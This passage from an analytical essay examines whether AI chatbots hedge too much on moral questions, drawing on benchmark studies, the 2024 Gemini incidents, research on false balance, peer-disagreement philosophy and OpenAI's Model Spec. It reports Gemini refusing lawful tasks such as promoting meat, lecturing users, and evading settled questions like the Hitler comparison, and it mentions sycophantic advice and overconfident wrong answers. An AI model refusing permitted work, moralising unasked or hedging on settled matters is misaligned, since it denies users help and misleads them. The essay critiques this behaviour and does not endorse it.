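An early test was MoralChoice, a dataset that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), it has 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with a short sentence of context and two possible actions. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions break some moral rule. For example, a relative asks for help to die, and one must either respect or refuse the request. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports that models tended to agree with people in the low-ambiguity scenarios. In the high-ambiguity ones, most models were uncertain, as well-calibrated models should be, but a few large commercial models shared clear preferences.

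Those models are long out of date, but few later tests put clear and ambiguous cases side by side like this. MoralChoice is weak for studying hedging because it measures only which action a model picks. A model could pick the right action in every clear scenario and still write three paragraphs on the merits of the wrong one when answering in free text.

A more recent test, *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026), covers only issues on which a reasonable person could take either side and on which developed countries have adopted different policies, such as sex work and nuclear power. Models placed themselves on a five-point scale between two opposed positions. Both large and small models rarely declared themselves neutral. They were often incoherent, but where they took sides, they agreed with one another to a remarkable degree. The rarity of neutral answers counts against a general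 habit of hedging, because a model with that habit could have chosen the midpoint. However, the incoherence suggests that many of the positions were not firmly held, and a five-point scale can't show how the models would have answered in their own words.

Tests in other formats give similar results. *IssueBench* (2025) asked models for help with writing about 212 political issues, nearly all of which lack a consensus. Every model had a clear default stance on at least 70% of them, though that stance was sometimes neutrality. GPT-4o-mini took a consistently positive or negative stance on 111 of the 212 issues. It tended to stay neutral or ambivalent on politically contested subjects such as the ethics of abortion. Where society does have a consensus, the models' defaults followed it. *MillStone* (2025) found that one of its nine models refused to take a position in more than 30% of its responses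 on 19 issues, especially controversial political ones, while the others rarely refused. In both studies, models were neutral mostly on issues that divide the public, rather than on all issues.

Russo and colleagues' results on forum quarrels also fit this pattern. Their models were too decisive where people were split, which is the opposite of reflexive hedging. But the study compared only verdicts, so it would have missed any unnecessary caveats.

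A firm verdict also doesn't always reflect a firm view. In one of Elkins and Chun's dilemmas, a repairman can't afford an operation for his daughter and could easily rob a store. When the proposal was "He should rob the store", commercial models from US companies agreed 40% of the time. When it was "He should not rob the store", they disagreed 98% of the time, as if they now almost always accepted the robbery. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes a similar bias to the order and phrasing of the answers rather than to changes in moral judgment. Whatever the cause, a bare yes or no is weak evidence of how certain a model is, and the models might sometimes have hedged if the test format had let them.

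*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced and varied responses when they wrote answers to questions without a consensus. When they judged other answers, they took definite positions, for example by favouring vegetarianism for health and environmental reasons. This would help explain why studies of written advice find hedging while studies with fixed options find firm opinions. It also means that a company can't predict how a model will grade answers from how it writes them. A model that gives balanced answers about eating meat might still give higher scores to answers that condemn it.

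### Where models hedge too much and too little

The evidence that models hedge too much is strongest for written advice from small, cheap models, particularly when someone describes a partner's harmful behaviour. Van Nuenen's figures probably overstate the problem, because the forum's users favour leaving a partner more than most advisers would. But calling a husband's surveillance of his wife "a challenging dynamic" is too weak by almost any standard.

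Models hedge too little on contested questions with fixed options, often choosing one side of an issue that divides informed people. They also hedge too little about facts. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers to factual questions and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so hedging did increase with error, but not by enough to be a useful warning. If models had learned to hedge everything, they would have hedged far more of their answers.

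The models in these studies are therefore more likely to have a narrow habit of hedging, limited to written answers about personal or political matters, than a general one. This habit might come from training on contested questions, graders that reward caveats, or instructions to stay out of political disputes, but none of these tests can distinguish between those causes.

The most direct test of reflexive hedging would use contrast pairs (two similarly worded questions, one settled and one contested), like the two about the diary. It would collect full written answers and separately record the verdict, the hedges and the space given to fringe positions. None of the studies described here does this. MoralChoice includes both kinds of question but no written answers, van Nuenen's study includes written answers but no panel of informed people, and DebateQA includes no settled questions. These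 studies also describe models' existing habits, so they don't show what disagreement-matched confidence would add.

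## What users complain about and what evasive answers do to them

On 25 February 2024, the pollster Nate Silver posted a reply from Gemini, Google's newly relaunched chatbot, to the question of who had harmed society more, "Elon tweeting memes or Hitler". According to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, Gemini replied that Elon Musk's tweets had drawn criticism as insensitive and harmful, that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths, and that it was "up to each individual to decide" who was worse. Business Today (2024) quotes a similar reply, which also mentions the deaths but adds that there is "no right or wrong answer".

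Both replies include the fact that settles the comparison, so a better knowledge of history would not have helped. Only the conclusion is missing.

BGR reports that other users got similar answers. The Wall Street Journal could not reproduce the exchange on the paid version the next day, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Both reports can be true, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the free and paid versions may have differed.

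### Refusals, lectures and noncommittal answers

Press coverage grouped the Hitler answer with other kinds of failure. Business Insider's *Google has a new 'woke' AI problem with Gemini* (2024) lists it beside Gemini's refusals to promote meat or fossil fuels. NDTV (2024) says Gemini appeared to impose ethical judgements on fossil fuels and transgender rights. TechRound reports that Gemini said it would "never" be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a trans woman, even if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

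| Complaint | Example from Gemini | What the user got |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Won't help promote meat | No help with a lawful task |
| Lecture | Passes ethical judgement on fossil fuels | A moral view the user may not have asked for |
| Noncommittal answer | Won't say whether Hitler did more harm than Musk's tweets | No verdict on a settled question |
| Fringe verdict | Would never misgender someone, even to prevent nuclear war | A firm answer that hardly anyone would accept |

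These failures need different remedies. Making Gemini readier to give moral verdicts might have fixed the Hitler answer but produced more lectures. The nuclear example also suggests that reflexive hedging isn't the whole explanation, since Gemini gave a firm answer to a question that sounds at least as moral as the one about Hitler.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery, separated the examples, calling the Hitler comparisons absurd and offensive and some of the others "merely controversial". This is close to the distinction between settled and contested questions. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is less precise. It lists "refusing to condemn pedophilia" among Gemini's faults. That would be a serious failure, but the summary, which an AI system wrote, doesn't make clear whether Gemini declined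 to answer or gave a balanced reply.

### Complaints from 2026

In February 2026, users on X complained that ChatGPT had answered "no" when asked whether Charlie Kirk, the assassinated conservative activist, was a good man, and "yes" when asked the same about George Floyd, whose murder by a police officer in 2020 led to worldwide protests. PJ Media's *ChatGPT, Grok Argue Charlie Kirk Wasn't 'Good'* (2026) objects to these one-word verdicts and just as strongly to the reply from Grok, Musk's chatbot, which refused to answer in one word, called the question "inherently subjective" and listed the views of Kirk's admirers and critics. PJ Media is a partisan site, so the article is evidence of the complaint and not of bias in either chatbot. But it shows that some users who object to a hedge would object to most verdicts too.

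Users also complain that models refuse or hesitate to answer political questions. Livemint's *Did ChatGPT convince users to vote for Kamala Harris?* describes a viral post in which ChatGPT argued for voting for Harris but declined to do the same for Donald Trump. Livemint did not verify the post, and another user who tried a similar request got an argument for Trump. That Privacy Guy's blog post *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026) describes pressing Gemini repeatedly in June before it would name one person as the biggest threat to world peace.

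*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which several models answered questions on hot-button political issues. Gemini gave both left-leaning and right-leaning positions in more than 90% of its answers, while the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. The criticism falls mainly on the one-sided model, which is fair if the questions really divide people. However, *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) reports on two studies suggesting that chatbots can steer users towards or away from religious perspectives even when their answers sound objective.

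None of these 2026 complaints is about a model evading a settled moral question. The Hitler answer is still the clearest public example of what critics fear from matching a model's confidence to how much people disagree.

### Tracing a complaint to a reward

This coverage doesn't link any of these chatbots to a reward for matching disagreement. GZERO Media quotes Google's explanation of the faults in Gemini's image generator. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model had become "way more cautious than we intended". The first mistake resembles reflexive hedging, because Google applied a habit that suits many requests to some where it made no sense. But Google didn't mention a reward, and its explanation concerns images, such as pictures of soldiers, rather than moral judgments.

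A memo from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did cover the tool's text answers. In the part quoted in Slashdot's *Google CEO Calls AI Tool's Controversial Responses 'Completely Unacceptable'*, he apologises for the answers but doesn't say what caused them. Silver blames political slant and releasing the tool months too early.

The same evasive reply could come from graders who like caveats, a written instruction to avoid comparing public figures, or a filter that reacts to Hitler's name. Outsiders can't tell from a screenshot which of these caused it. Google could find out by removing one at a time and asking the question again.

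Research on factual answers suggests that ordinary training on human preferences pushes models towards confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) and *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) both cite earlier work in which raters preferred answers that sounded certain. Raters may prefer something else on moral questions, where a firm answer can offend them, but we can't tell from users' complaints whether they do. People post the replies that shock them, so screenshots don't even show how often a model evades.

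### Whether people want a committed answer

No published poll seems to have asked people directly whether they want a committed answer to a moral question. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes closest among large surveys. About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each and ranked four possible replies to every prompt. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on the rules about expressing uncertainty.

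High agreement means that participants ranked replies much as OpenAI's rules would. It doesn't show that people like hedging, because those rules also call for plain answers where there is no moral ambiguity. OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal reply may be subjective, so the survey provides little evidence about settled questions. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, which may have raised its agreement with the participants. OpenAI has published the data, so a researcher could check whether people ranked committed replies above noncommittal ones, at least on contested questions.

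### What readers infer from two sides

Earlier sections suggested that a model could avoid false balance by reporting how many people hold each view. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether such a count is enough.

In the second of two sets of experiments, 393 people each read one of four statements about economics. Everyone saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants, chosen at random, also read a short comment from one economist on each side. Two of the statements had strong support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. The other two statements divided the panel. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed with one about the effect of a higher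 minimum wage.

On the statements with strong support, people who read the two comments thought the economists agreed less, even though they had seen the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments hardly changed how much agreement people perceived. The order of the percentages and comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

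The extra damage on high-consensus issues was modest, accounting for only about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. It was not statistically significant on one of Koehler's three measures, which asked participants to guess how many of 20 further economists would agree. In the earlier experiments, participants estimated films' overall scores from counts of good, mixed and bad reviews. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews made them less able to tell widely praised films from ones that divided critics. This effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt first and so could not skip it (0.59 standard deviations, against 0.29 and 0.35).

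A chatbot could therefore report that 98 of 100 philosophers condemn slavery, add a paragraph for each side, and still leave readers with an exaggerated sense of disagreement. How it presents the majority view may also matter. Northwestern University (2022) describes a study in which both-sides coverage of climate change led people to doubt the scientific consensus, but a statement stressing the broader agreement among experts reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers. Neither this study nor Koehler's covered moral questions, where readers may care less about what experts think, and Koehler measured people's impressions of expert opinion rather than their own opinions.

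Koehler suggests that people may forget that someone picked the dissenting comment because it dissents, or that two opposing comments may make them think opinion is evenly split. Philosophers add an explanation based on Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that a cooperative speaker says only what is relevant. If a trusted source includes an opposing view, readers reasonably infer that the view deserves consideration. They treat its inclusion as a sign of how strong the evidence is, which matters most when they can't judge the arguments themselves.

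The source may have included the view for another reason, for example to report who holds it or to show how weak it is, but readers can't see that intention. Readers who conclude that the question is open have reasoned sensibly from a misleading answer. Since this inference was predictable, most of the responsibility lies with whoever chose to present the question that way.

This account applies less to readers who already know the answer. Someone who sees Gemini's reply about Hitler is more likely to lose respect for Gemini than to think better of Hitler. The danger is greater for someone who is unsure, like the woman in van Nuenen's study whose husband timed her trips to the grocery store. If a chatbot answers her with equal sympathy for both spouses, she may conclude that his behaviour is normal.

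The inference also depends on the chatbot seeming to choose what it includes. Users who notice that it adds an opposing view to every moral answer may stop inferring anything from it. That would protect them from false balance about slavery, but they would also ignore caveats they need about eating meat.

### Hedges on correct answers

Poelitz and colleagues measured how misplaced hedges affect trust. They showed 210 adults in the UK recorded exchanges from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks one. Participants judged whether each pick was right and chose whether to accept, question or change it. The model was right about 36% of the time. The four groups in the table had to rely on the model's messages, while a fifth group could see the puzzle board.

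| Model's message | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |

For the third row, the researchers used the answer key to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. These hedges helped people reject errors, with little loss in acceptance of correct moves. For the last row, they placed hedges using the model's own stated uncertainty, which was a poor guide to which moves were wrong. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 13 were correct. Participants accepted these correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when other participants saw the same moves described without a hedge.

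That is a large drop, but it is based on 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues don't report a significance test. People accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often, with the rate rising from 56% to 62%. This could be chance, but people may also have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the model was sure.

Puzzles have correct answers, but these participants had no way to check the move. A chatbot's caveat would make few people doubt that slavery was wrong. The result is more relevant to settled questions that are unfamiliar to the user, who then depends on the model in much the same way. It also shows that fewer hedges are not always better, because the original messages rarely expressed doubt and left people unable to tell right moves from wrong ones.

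### The case for holding back

Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on strongly worded AI replies about 65% of the time. They recruited 45 bilingual English speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. On a separate test in English, 11% of the strongly worded answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong. Multiplying that by the reliance rate in English, 66%, gives about a 7% chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and someone relies on it.

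People relied less on hedged answers, but the effect was smaller in Japanese, whose speakers hedge more routinely. The questions were deliberately hard, which makes people readier to accept help. Most users know more about right and wrong than about facts such as the capital of Kiribati, so the results may not carry over to moral questions.

AI advice can change moral judgements. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice on trolley dilemmas swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering AI advice made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. People also rated answers more favourably when the answers blamed them less.

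If millions of people ask the same chatbot about eating meat, an answer that takes a side could move many of them in one direction on a question that informed people still disagree about. This is a strong reason for not taking sides on contested questions. It is a much weaker reason on settled questions, because moving people towards the answer that nearly all informed people accept does little harm, and a balanced reply may move them away from it.

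Softer wording can also make criticism easier to hear. Isley and colleagues collected replies telling users of a Reddit forum that they had been in the wrong, and had language models rewrite them to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict. Receptive wording signals willingness to engage with the other person's view through hedging, acknowledging that view, stressing points of agreement and phrasing things positively.

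Two hundred participants compared the versions. They rated the rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person would be more likely to listen to them. The pattern held among participants who agreed the person had been in the wrong. AI-written replies, which were already softer, gained only 0.13 points from rewriting.

These ratings measure what participants expected, and nobody observed whether the forum users would listen. The study also excluded sensitive subjects such as abuse. Every reply contained a verdict, so the results support giving a verdict gently but don't support omitting it.

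Changing the tone can also change the verdict by accident. Isley and colleagues presented each quarrel to a model twice, once from the user's side and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 meant the model was equally lenient to the user in both versions, and a higher score meant it favoured the user when hearing the user's side. Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote an answer and then revised its tone, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the wording still became much more receptive.

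Stray (2025) makes a political case for reticence in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Stray expects AI systems to become people's main source of information about politics, and warns that they will change political beliefs, at best as a poorly understood side effect and at worst because someone uses them to manipulate people. To reduce this risk, Stray proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should seem fair to as many people as possible on each side, and to the same percentage of each. An answer on abortion that 90% of one side and 30% of the other considered fair would fail this test.

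The same test would produce false balance if applied to slavery. If 95% of people who condemn slavery thought an answer was fair and only 5% of its few defenders did, a model could close the gap only by making the answer seem fairer to the defenders or less fair to everyone else. Stray avoids this by limiting the test to controversial topics, so a developer who adopts it must first decide which topics are controversial.

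## Deciding which moral questions are settled

Any rule that reserves hedging for contested moral questions requires someone to decide first which questions are contested. It is easy to classify the wrongness of slavery as settled and the ethics of eating meat as contested. Many other questions are harder to classify, and the obvious tests can give conflicting results.

### Four tests on three cases

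A developer could use any of these tests to decide whether a question is settled:

- Panel test: at least 95% of a panel of informed people give the same answer.
- Theory test: consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists reach the same answer, each from their own theory.
- Reasons test: the arguments for one answer are far better than those for any other.
- List test: the answer follows from an agreed document, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948.

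In one borderline case, a prisoner has hidden a bomb that will kill a hundred people and refuses to say where it is. Would it be wrong to torture the prisoner to find out?

| Test | Slavery | Eating meat | Torturing the prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Settled, if 98 of 100 panelists condemn it | Contested, since philosophers split almost evenly | Probably contested, but someone would have to ask |
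| Theory | Settled | Contested | Contested, because consequentialists can accept torture that saves a hundred lives and many deontologists can't |
| Reasons | Settled | Contested | Contested as described, much less so for real interrogations |
| List | Settled by Article 4, which bans slavery | No answer, since the declaration doesn't cover animals | Settled by Article 5, which bans torture and lists no exceptions |

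The panel test follows from the definition of a settled question and works for any question a developer can write down, but the result depends on which threshold the developer chooses. Just under 82% of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey called first-trimester abortion permissible, so it would count as settled at a threshold of 80%, while none of the survey's applied moral questions would count as settled at 95%.

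Chance also affects the result when agreement is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer draws 100 experts at random and counts a question as settled if at least 95 agree. The question will pass about 98% of the time if 98% of all experts agree, 62% of the time if 95% agree, and about 6% of the time if 90% agree. A developer who gets a result in the low or middle nineties should ask more experts before deciding.

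The theory test shows whether people agree for different reasons. Consequentialists object to the suffering slavery causes, deontologists to treating people as property, and virtue ethicists to the cruelty of owning someone. A conclusion that people reach from different starting points is less likely to be a shared mistake. However, Aristotle, on whom most virtue ethicists still draw, argued that some people are slaves by nature. Virtue ethicists now reject that argument, so the result of the theory test depends partly on present-day agreement.

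The theory test can also make a question look contested when hardly anyone doubts the answer. Almost everyone would condemn a surgeon who secretly killed a healthy patient and used the organs to save five others, but the simplest form of consequentialism permits the killing.

When applying the reasons test, it helps to separate facts from values. Slavery's defenders relied on false claims, for example that enslaved people were unable to run their own lives, and they gave those people's interests little or no weight. Correcting these errors leaves almost nothing of their defence. In the debate over eating meat, people who have all the facts about pigs and nutrition right can still disagree about how much an animal's pain counts.

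The torture case contains two questions. In the story, the interrogators know they have the right person and that torture will produce the truth in time. Real interrogators know neither, and a government that permits torture for emergencies may end up using it in much less serious cases. Someone could therefore think torture justified in the story and still oppose any law that allows it. "Should the police be allowed to torture suspects?" is much closer to settled than the question about the prisoner, and giving both the same hedged answer ignores that difference.

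The weakness of the reasons test is that someone has to judge the arguments. If a company leaves this to its model, the company may not be able to tell a good judgment from a prejudice the model picked up in training.

A fixed list, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is public, and a company can't quietly change it. But it doesn't cover most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to tell a friend that her husband is cheating. It also contains items that informed people dispute. Article 24 gives everyone a right to "periodic holidays with pay", and a model that treated this as settled would have to present reasonable objections to compulsory paid leave as fringe.

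The developer should use the panel test to decide most cases, since it also covers everyday questions. The other tests are more useful as checks on it. If a panel divides over something the declaration bans, as it might with the prisoner, the developer should check the wording carefully before teaching a model that torture is an open question.

### Whether disagreement is a reason for doubt

The panel test assumes that a model should be less sure of an answer when informed people disagree about it. Philosophers have argued over this assumption for about two decades, mostly by asking what two equally capable people should do when they study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

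Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view". A person considers someone a peer on a question if, before thinking it through, they would expect the two of them to be equally likely to be right in a disagreement. On Elga's view, when peers disagree, each should be only 50% confident of being the one who is right, even one who has judged the evidence perfectly.

In the argument's example, two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging close horse races disagree about which horse won. Suppose each could reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever this happened. After 100 disagreements, each would expect to have been right in about 70 of them and would conclude that the other was the worse judge. But they would have compared only their opinions, without checking any results, and that can't show whose judgment is better.

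The equal weight view seems to require suspending judgment on almost everything controversial, a result that critics call spinelessness. On most political and moral questions, a thoughtful person has equally thoughtful friends with a wide range of opinions, and the view would give all of those opinions equal weight.

Elga replies that these friends are rarely peers in the required sense. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth got most of these wrong. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it, and she can keep her conviction. Multiplication is different, because Ann can judge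 Beth's arithmetic without relying on her own answer to the disputed problem.

This may save Ann's convictions, but it doesn't help a company choose a panel. Ann would leave out Beth and everyone who thinks like her, which would make Ann's view of abortion look settled, and Beth's panel would do the same for the opposite view. Elga's reply also protects bad convictions. A slaveholder in 1800 could have dismissed abolitionists in the same way, since they probably disagreed with him about race and scripture too.

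Thomas Kelly took a different approach, which Elga calls the "right-reasons view". A person who has read the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion, and a peer who has misread it should change theirs. On this view, an abolitionist among slaveholders would have had no reason to back down. But people who misread the evidence usually feel just as sure, so nobody can reliably follow the rule "keep your view if you are right". Kelly later adopted a compromise that counts both the original evidence and the peer's opinion.

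David Christensen is more sympathetic to giving ground in a disagreement, but one of his examples is awkward for that view. Two friends work out each person's share of the bill for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other $280. The one who got $28 surely needn't treat the answers as equally likely. Elga says this is consistent with the equal weight view, because before doing the sum that person would have expected to be right if the friend's answer looked insane. But if the friend finds $28 equally insane, and each friend has been right in about half of their past disputes of this kind, that person is back to 50% confidence. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, also defends equal weight but finds both Christensen's and Elga's explanations of such examples inadequate.

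A panelist who defends slavery today is in a similar position to the friend whose answer was $280. We can reasonably think the panelist has made a mistake even before we find it. But how absurd an answer seems depends on what people are used to, and many people once found abolition absurd.

A company usually can't tell which of the people who disagree are peers. Sherman (2015), in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*, argues that people in this position can sometimes stay confident if they find justifiable reasons to think their opponents less credible. This is more useful to a developer than Elga's reply because it requires reasons that others can inspect. For example, a developer could treat a panelist as less credible because their defence of slavery depends on false claims about history, but not because of their politics.

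None of these positions supports rewarding a model for matching the panel's share. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently assessed a question, one's own assessment should get only a hundredth of the weight. Disagreement-matched confidence goes further and gives the model's own assessment no weight, even if it has found a flaw in the majority's argument. Real experts also rarely meet Elga's condition of independence, as noted earlier.

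The equal weight view also faces a problem when applied to itself. Some of its supporters' peers reject it, so it seems to require those supporters to become less confident in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that this refutes the fully general version, and recommends moving toward peers' opinions on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. A developer faces a smaller version of the problem. People dispute which test of settledness is right, and a panel can't resolve that dispute unless the developer has already decided to trust panels, so someone has to choose a test and defend the choice.

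### Whether moral experts deserve the weight

Choosing a panel also assumes that some people are better than others at moral questions. In "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise" (2008), Sarah McGrath argued that a belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and there is no more reason to think that person mistaken than to think oneself mistaken. She concluded that many beliefs about disputed moral questions are therefore not knowledge. Deferring to moral experts doesn't easily solve this problem, because they are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but there is no similar way to check a moral philosopher's judgments.

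McGrath's argument supports only modest confidence about eating meat, where each side has plenty of careful defenders. It doesn't give us reason to doubt that slavery is wrong, because we would have more reason to doubt almost any defender of slavery than to doubt ourselves.

In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented hypothetical moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. In a 2015 follow-up, philosophers who reported expertise on the issues being tested were no less affected by the order, and telling participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect.

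These findings count against the view that philosophical training makes moral judgment more stable. But the studies used difficult cases, including trolley problems, where a small influence can change someone's verdict. Nobody has shown that changing the order of questions leads philosophers to accept slavery. The studies give a company that surveys a panel reason to randomise the question order and to read little into the difference between a 56% share and a 60% one, but no reason to distrust near-unanimity.

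Philosophers are still worth including, though for a more modest reason than the word "expert" suggests. They know the standard arguments and replies, so when nearly all of them accept a view, it has probably survived serious criticism. But people who work with couples may have more relevant knowledge than philosophers about whether it is acceptable for a husband to time his wife's trips to the grocery store.

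### When the consensus was wrong

In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, whatever their descent or colour. Three successive Quaker meetings passed the protest on or declined to judge it, and the Quakers of the Philadelphia region did not ban their members from owning slaves until 1776.

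A panel of educated Europeans in 1688 would probably have found slavery acceptable by a wide margin. A model trained to match that panel's split of opinion would have treated the Germantown protest against slavery as a fringe position and lost reward for agreeing with it. Some of today's settled answers may be just as wrong, and the people who could correct them may look like cranks.

The panel of 1688 wasn't informed in the relevant sense, because it left out enslaved people, who knew the most about slavery. This is a good reason to recruit panelists with direct experience of a practice, but the worry remains because a present-day panel may have a similar gap. Animals can't answer surveys, and if later generations come to regard factory farming as a great wrong, they may say that the panels of the 2020s left out those with the most at stake.

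Someone who argues that "people were terribly mistaken about slavery, so be cautious about every moral consensus" already treats it as settled that slavery was wrong. The objection therefore supports some humility, but not doubt about whether slavery was wrong.

The fact that some fringe moral views later proved right doesn't justify giving every view equal room. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people now hold 100 fringe positions on settled questions and two of them will turn out to be right. A model that presents all 100 as live options helps readers with two and misleads them about 98. Equal room would have helped the Germantown Quakers when they protested slavery in 1688, but it would help slavery's defenders just as much today, because the rule ignores the quality of their arguments.

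The Quakers needed someone to answer their argument. A model can do this for users and still give committed answers, without including a paragraph for the other side every time. It can say that slavery was wrong and explain why, then respond to a user's counterargument on its merits instead of repeating that nearly everyone disagrees. If the counterargument is good, the model should say so, even on a settled question.

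The objection is more damaging to disagreement-matched confidence than to the panel test. A developer can use the panel only to decide how much space a view gets and still let the model follow an argument to its conclusion. But treating the panel's share as the correct confidence penalises the model whenever it is right before the panel is. Repeating the survey every few years would only partly solve this, since the target changes only after people have changed their minds.

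### OpenAI's rules

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should give balanced answers to disputed questions and generally take no stance on euthanasia, but they should avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity. Examples in the version dated October 27, 2025 show how OpenAI separates the two kinds of question.

| Question | Approved answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Yes, of course | Calls it a complex question |
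| Would it be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war? (yes or no only) | "Yes" | "No", or an answer that calls the question complex |
| Is it okay to celebrate Independence Day? | "Absolutely!" | Urges critical reflection and activism |
| Should taxes on the wealthy go up? | A paragraph for each side and no verdict | None given |
| Do you believe in affirmative action? | Claims no opinion and offers perspectives, or gives both sides | None given |
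| What is a jirga (a council of elders), and do Afghans still use them? | Explains their value and the criticism of them | Says modern courts should probably replace them |

The nuclear question resembles the one that users had mocked Google's Gemini over, and the approved answer avoids both ways of getting it wrong. If a user insists that the model pick a side in an unspecified debate, the model flips an imaginary coin in the approved reply. That is a candid way to avoid a contested question, but it would be a bad reply if the debate were about slavery.

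OpenAI also wants its models to argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks. One approved answer makes the case that Stalin was a good leader, after first noting that his regime caused millions of deaths. This is close to the openness that the history of slavery supports, because anyone can ask for the argument, but other answers about Stalin don't have to include it.

Under another instruction, the model should not offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user, even where there is no moral ambiguity. Read strictly, this conflicts with the instruction to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The most sensible reading is that the model should give its verdict and reasons without lecturing.

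The larger gap is that the rules cover what the model should do when a question has no moral ambiguity, but not how to recognise such a question. Nearly all the examples are easy, such as tall athletes, which is plainly a settled question, and tax rates, which is plainly a contested one. Independence Day is the most interesting example because some Americans object to celebrating it. OpenAI reasonably treats the question as a request for reassurance about a personal choice, but a user could also want reassurance when asking about eating meat.

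OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company prefers written rules. It argues that intelligence alone can't show a model which trade-offs to make, because models often work in areas with no single moral answer that everyone can accept. Written rules also give the public something to dispute. The company adds that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

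That is a fair reason not to let a model overrule its users, but OpenAI still has to make some moral judgments. Someone at the company has to decide that slavery has no valid opposing perspective and that euthanasia has several. *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on a Reason blog written mostly by law professors, called the February 2025 version "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral", citing its bans on praising violent extremism and demeaning protected groups. The observation is correct, but rules that reject false neutrality can't be neutral about slavery, so it is a criticism only of a company that claims complete neutrality.

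Public input is one way to make these decisions less arbitrary. After the 2025 survey described earlier, OpenAI changed some of its rules where participants disagreed with them. The same method could help sort moral questions, as long as the survey included settled questions as well as subjective ones.

Developers can also tell a model to argue one side instead of giving a balanced answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply does so even though the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI has promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. In other companies' apps, a one-sided answer to a contested question may therefore reflect the developer's choice rather than the model's training.

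### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised the rules since October 2025. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This could affect how models answer loaded questions such as "Why were slaves better off than free workers?"

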